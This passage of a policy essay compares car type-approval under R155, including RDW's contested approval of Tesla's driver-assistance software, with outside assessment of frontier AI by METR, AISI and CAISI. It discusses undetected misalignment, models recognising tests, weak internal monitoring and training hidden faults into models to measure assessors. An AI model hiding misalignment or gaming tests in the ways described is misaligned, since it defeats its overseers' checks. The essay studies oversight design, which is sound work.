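Carmakers' associations wanted the text to stay as it was, so that their members could keep using several authorities (GlobalAutoRegs' *EV and Hydrogen Fuel-Cell Vehicle Retrofits*). In June they suggested a milder rule, under which the carmaker would give the second authority more information about its management system on request, and that authority could refuse approval if the information was insufficient. In September they argued that several authorities would end up approving the same management system, and that the legal consequences of one authority challenging a certificate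 were unclear. They wanted authorities to be able to use each other's certificates by mutual agreement.

A task force discussed the question on 3 September without reaching consensus. Later that month the working party adopted an amended version of the governments' proposal, which goes to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026).

Repeated audits cost money, as the carmakers say, but they would also show whether authorities are equally strict. If two authorities pass a company and a third fails it, at least one of them has made a mistake or uses a different standard. Nobody can detect such differences when every country relies on a single audit.

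The new rule would stop a carmaker from getting its certificate from a lenient authority and using it with a stricter one, but the carmaker could still take all its applications to the lenient authority. EU law forbids a second attempt elsewhere after a refusal, but a company can sound out several authorities before it applies. Authorities tell each other about refusals under R155 (5.2), but there appear to be no public figures, so outsiders cannot tell how common this is.

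### Tesla and the Dutch authority

RDW, the Dutch authority, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026. The case shows in unusual detail how an authority deals with a determined manufacturer. It concerns driver assistance, not R155, but RDW also grants R155 approvals.

Reuters journalists obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), which carries their investigation, reports that Tesla repeatedly tried to make RDW's examination less intensive, and had some success in setting the terms of the tests. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, describes several of the exchanges:

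- In November 2024 a Tesla employee wrote that the company's leaders would "measure the goodwill" of RDW by whether tests began that month.
- In April 2025 Tesla objected to a bill of €365,000 for five months of work and said it would not pay until it had an hourly account for every employee involved.
- A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority could reduce its effort.
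- Tesla wanted its own test reports to replace a visit by an inspector, and RDW offered to watch some of the tests remotely.
- When Tesla resisted a meeting about its software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not question their quality.

Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation read the exchanges for Reuters, and RDW's conciliatory replies made them doubt its impartiality. RDW did not comment on the emails but said that contact with manufacturers is routine and does not compromise its independence.

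The emails show pressure and some concessions, but they do not show that RDW approved an unsafe system. RDW says it did more than 3,000 hours of its own testing, on tracks and public roads and in extreme weather, and checked how Tesla collected its data. The reply about software updates is the most worrying, because a later update can change what the authority tested.

#### What the safety figures prove

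By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas fitted with the software had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. At the American rate of one death per 100 million miles, ordinary drivers would cause an average of 0.15 deaths over that distance and have an 86% chance of causing none. The absence of deaths would therefore be weak evidence of safety. RDW's "relevant incidents" presumably include less serious events, so its statement would be more informative if it explained what it counted.

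Tesla's research for European regulators was weaker still. Seven traffic safety researchers examined it for Reuters and said it contained no evidence that the software prevents fatal crashes. Tesla compared cars driven by its own professionals with cars driven by ordinary owners. The professionals had driven too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla used substitutes such as how often drivers honked or braked hard. RDW also compared test vehicles with ordinary recent Teslas, so its evidence may have the same weakness if professionals drove the test vehicles.

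RDW wrote when it granted the approval that the system was safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver strictly. In June, RDW called the system "at least as safe". It did not explain the difference between the two statements.

#### What the other countries did

EU-wide approval of Tesla's self-driving software requires votes from 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. A Swedish transport authority wanted the EU to reject the software unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal (2026), in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). France's transport minister also refused to accept it in its current form, according to Reuters. Denmark and Estonia approved it nationally, and officials in both countries pointed out that the driver remains responsible. Germany's transport minister backed fast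 approval across the EU in October (Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*).

On 3 November RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut in how far its software may exceed the speed limit. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the margin fell from 50% to 10%, which lowers the software's top speed on a 50 km/h street from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. Tesla probably made the change to win votes. If so, other countries' objections corrected something that the first authority had accepted.

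However, the other countries' regulators are relying heavily on RDW's research to decide how to vote. Twenty-seven votes are much less reassuring if most depend on one assessment. Kirkham and Mannes reported in August that regulators keep the safety data confidential (*Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, 2026), so outsiders can't check that assessment either. Norway's road agency has told drivers that Tesla's published statistics make the cars look safer than the data under review does.

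The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a nonprofit group, objects to the procedure itself. Its *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that a vote for Tesla would oblige the European Commission to start changing the general rules on driver assistance. A closed committee would thus make an important policy decision without outside input. The vote may take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

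An AI authority would have so few applicants that its reputation, and perhaps its budget, would depend on handling each one smoothly. A law should at least fix the fee and require payment in advance, so that a developer cannot bargain for a lighter examination by withholding payment.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic is the closest thing to an outside audit of a frontier developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risks from the company's own models. It argues that severe misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, is unlikely to exist undetected and to cause a catastrophe. The report lists several limitations of this argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

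METR reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and they were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the internal version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

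METR's review was roughly like judging a car from the manufacturer's risk assessment without testing it. METR could find gaps in the argument but could not check whether the facts in it were true. It could only say that it was unsure, whereas an R155 authority would also have tested the car and could have refused approval.

#### More access, less disclosure

METR's access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it would let six METR staff use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team does. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the company also gave them hardware and a place to work, and that it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

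On 5 November METR published two results of a high-access assessment, one of which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Anthropic at least let METR disclose the removals and say which conclusions they affected.

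The other result was a partial disagreement. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). So assessors who work closely with a company can still contradict it in public. But readers have to trust METR's judgment because they cannot see much of what it is based on.

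#### Whether METR is independent enough

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

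The last point is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors for findings it dislikes, but Anthropic can. The criticism of METR's ties is also fair, though hard to act on quickly, because most people who understand frontier models well have worked with or for the companies that build them. METR does not depend on a single developer for its experience, however. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

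Staffing limits how quickly an authority can test a system. RDW's tests of one Tesla system took 3,000 hours, which is twelve and a half weeks of work for six people working 40 hours a week. If testing a frontier AI model took that long, the developer might have released another model by the time the tests were finished.

### The British and American institutes

Governments have their own assessors. Britain's AISI, part of a government department, started in 2023 with £100 million and has hired more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and began with a budget of about $10 million. AISI is therefore much closer to having the people an approval authority would need, although most frontier developers are American.

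Both institutes get access to unreleased models mainly through voluntary agreements. This has worked well for testing dangerous abilities such as hacking, where the evaluators need the model and ample computing power. It works less well for questions about the company, such as whether managers ignored a warning, because those require internal records and interviews, which a developer can refuse.

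Neither institute can block a model's release. AISI can publish an alarming result, and the US government can put pressure on a company, as it did with GPT-5.6. The licensed verification organisations that some American bills propose would add staff but would not by themselves create the power to block a release.

AISI's lack of power has one advantage, since developers may share more with an evaluator they have no reason to fear. If AISI became an approval authority, it would need a legal right to the information it now gets through cooperation.

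### When a refusal deserves trust

Suppose one in ten models submitted for approval has a serious hidden fault, and an authority's tests catch 80% of the faulty models but wrongly fail 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 models, the authority would correctly refuse eight and wrongly refuse nine. More than half of its refusals would be mistakes, and it would still approve two faulty models. If the tests wrongly failed only 1% of sound models, the authority would make about one mistaken refusal for every eight correct ones.

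Nobody knows these rates for any AI assessor, but an authority could measure them before it used its power. Developers could deliberately train hidden faults into some models and submit them alongside normal ones, without telling the assessors which were which. Two teams could also examine the same models separately, to show how often they agree. R155 authorities could do the same with cars, but unfortunately nobody requires them to.

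The authority would also need a legal right to examine the model's training records, the logs of its use inside the company, and the model itself without its filters. It would need enough staff to finish an assessment within weeks, and rules to stop assessors from moving straight to a company they had just examined. It should publish its criteria in advance and its reasons afterwards, leaving out only details that would help attackers or competitors. A developer should be able to appeal to people who did not make the original decision and who can see all the evidence.

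From the start, an AI authority could refuse applications that lack the necessary evidence, as R155 authorities must. It takes far less expertise to see that Calder never tested Heron for hidden instructions than to prove that Heron is dangerous. Refusals for missing evidence would also be easier to defend on appeal, as long as the authority had told developers beforehand what evidence it wanted.
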